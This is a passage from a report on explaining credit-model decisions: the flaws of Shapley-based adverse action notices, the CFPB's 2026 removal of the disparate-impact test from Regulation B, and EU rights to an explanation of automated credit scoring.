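| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Utilisation gets 2 because it adds 4 in the half of the orders where it switches after credit history, and nothing in the other half. Credit history also gets 2, because it adds 4 only when it switches after utilisation. A notice with two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either utilisation or credit history alone would help her more.

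Suppose she needs to lower her log odds by 6 to get the loan. If she deals with both stated reasons, her log odds fall by only 5.5 and the lender refuses her again. Dealing with utilisation and delinquency would have lowered them by 7. If the high utilisation is a mistake in her credit file, the notice gives her no reason to look for it.

Shanklin and colleagues also work out what standard the procedure implicitly applies to a notice. For notices that name k factors, choosing the largest shares gives the same ranking as this correlation:

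Corr(s(x) − s(x without D), |N ∩ D| / k)

Here s(x) is the applicant's log odds of default, and N is the set of factors named in the notice. D is a random group of factors whose values are replaced with the reference's, drawn with weights from the Shapley formula. A notice ranks highly if the applicant's risk tends to fall further when D contains more of the factors it names. The applicant's real file has both a credit history problem and a utilisation problem, and correcting either would remove the whole penalty. But in many of these comparisons D already contains credit history, so adding utilisation changes nothing, and this lowers utilisation's rank.

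Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. If the penalty of 4 applied whenever either factor was bad, correcting only one would leave the penalty in place. Both factors would score zero, and the notice might mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement rule, but they argue that a lender using Shapley shares should explain why dividing a joint effect is the right way to choose which factors to report to an applicant.

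The procedure allows several reference profiles, but the bank researchers' illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer an applicant close to the cut-off for approval, because the notice is supposed to explain why this person was refused rather than approved. If the reference is very strong, the top factor on the list could be one on which most successful applicants also fall short.

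The way an attribution method divides a joint effect between features could also hide a prohibited reason. Suppose the penalty of 4 applied only to women with a career gap, and the reference were a man without one. Gender and the gap would get 2 each, and a two-reason notice would again list delinquency and inquiries. If the reference were a woman without a gap, gender would get 0 and the gap the full 4. The notice would then list the applicant's career gap but not her gender, although a man with the same gap would have had no penalty.

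### What the 2026 rule changed

Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, a lender could once be liable for a rule that looked neutral but disproportionately affected women, unless the rule met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well with less disparity. The CFPB removed this "effects test" in a final rule published in April 2026. The change took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

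The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex and other characteristics. In the Federal Register text *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB reads this as a ban on disparate treatment alone, because the Act has no wording about effects comparable to "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Opponents argued that the congressional reports behind the 1976 Act endorsed an effects test and that regulators had applied one for decades.

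Some of them also warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB answered that a neutral policy can still break the law if it is a proxy or pretext for discrimination. It added that liability for effects could burden developers whose models might expand access to credit.

The ban on disparate treatment remains, but it covers a proxy only if somebody designed or applied it with discriminatory intent. The most important attribution question under Regulation B is therefore now whether the model uses the applicant's sex itself. Interventional Shapley values can indicate whether it does, and a paired test can confirm it. Proxies are harder, because an attribution can show that a model relies on "husband" but not why a developer kept that field. Evidence of intent has to come from people and documents, such as messages about the choice of features or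 a record that someone saw the effect on women and chose the field for that reason. The development records that Selbst and Barocas recommend would also help, although a lender that fears a lawsuit now has a motive to keep fewer of them.

Other analyses now matter less under federal law. Hurlin and colleagues found features whose removal made a model's approvals more equal with little loss of accuracy. Under the old test, a refused applicant could have used such a result to argue that the lender had a less discriminatory alternative. Under the amended regulation, the lender now has to adopt the alternative only if it chose the original feature with discriminatory intent.

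Several other rules still apply. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumer lawyers by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), notes that the CFPB left the section on adverse action notices unchanged. Borrowers can still challenge disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, the NCLC points to state law, which it considers strong in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York. A national lender therefore still has good reason to compare approval rates for women and men.

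The change may not last. Courts interpret the Act for themselves, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though the CFPB criticises those decisions for not analysing the Act's text. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to have the rule struck down. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations are suing in Massachusetts, in the October case that Rouzer announced. The National Consumer Law Center represents those plaintiffs, so its guide is a partisan source on whether the rule is lawful, but it is useful on what other laws cover.

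### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to more than a list of reasons when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. They can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on credit scores arose from a phone contract worth €10 a month.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a mobile phone operator turned down a customer, CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient, but the company gave her nothing further, and the authority enforcing the decision sided with the company. When CK went back to court, an expert concluded that she needed her own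 data (including her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to disclose a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate. Without such a list, a company, as an interested party, could describe a rule it hadn't used.

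The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, according to CDBF's legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. If it claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

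The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. That is close to a paired test, and it could reveal far more than a list of principal reasons to a woman refused because of a small gender deduction. But if the company tells her only what would have happened with lower debts, she still won't find out what would have happened had she been a man.

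Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The right could matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with a model's help, since the GDPR provision concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

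It is less clear when applicants can use the Article 86 right. The Act's rules for the listed high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation moved the main compliance deadline to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems, so the postponement may not cover it, in which case the right already applies. A lender could argue that the right depends on the high-risk classification and so can't apply before the classification rules do. For now, the GDPR gives refused applicants a more secure legal basis.
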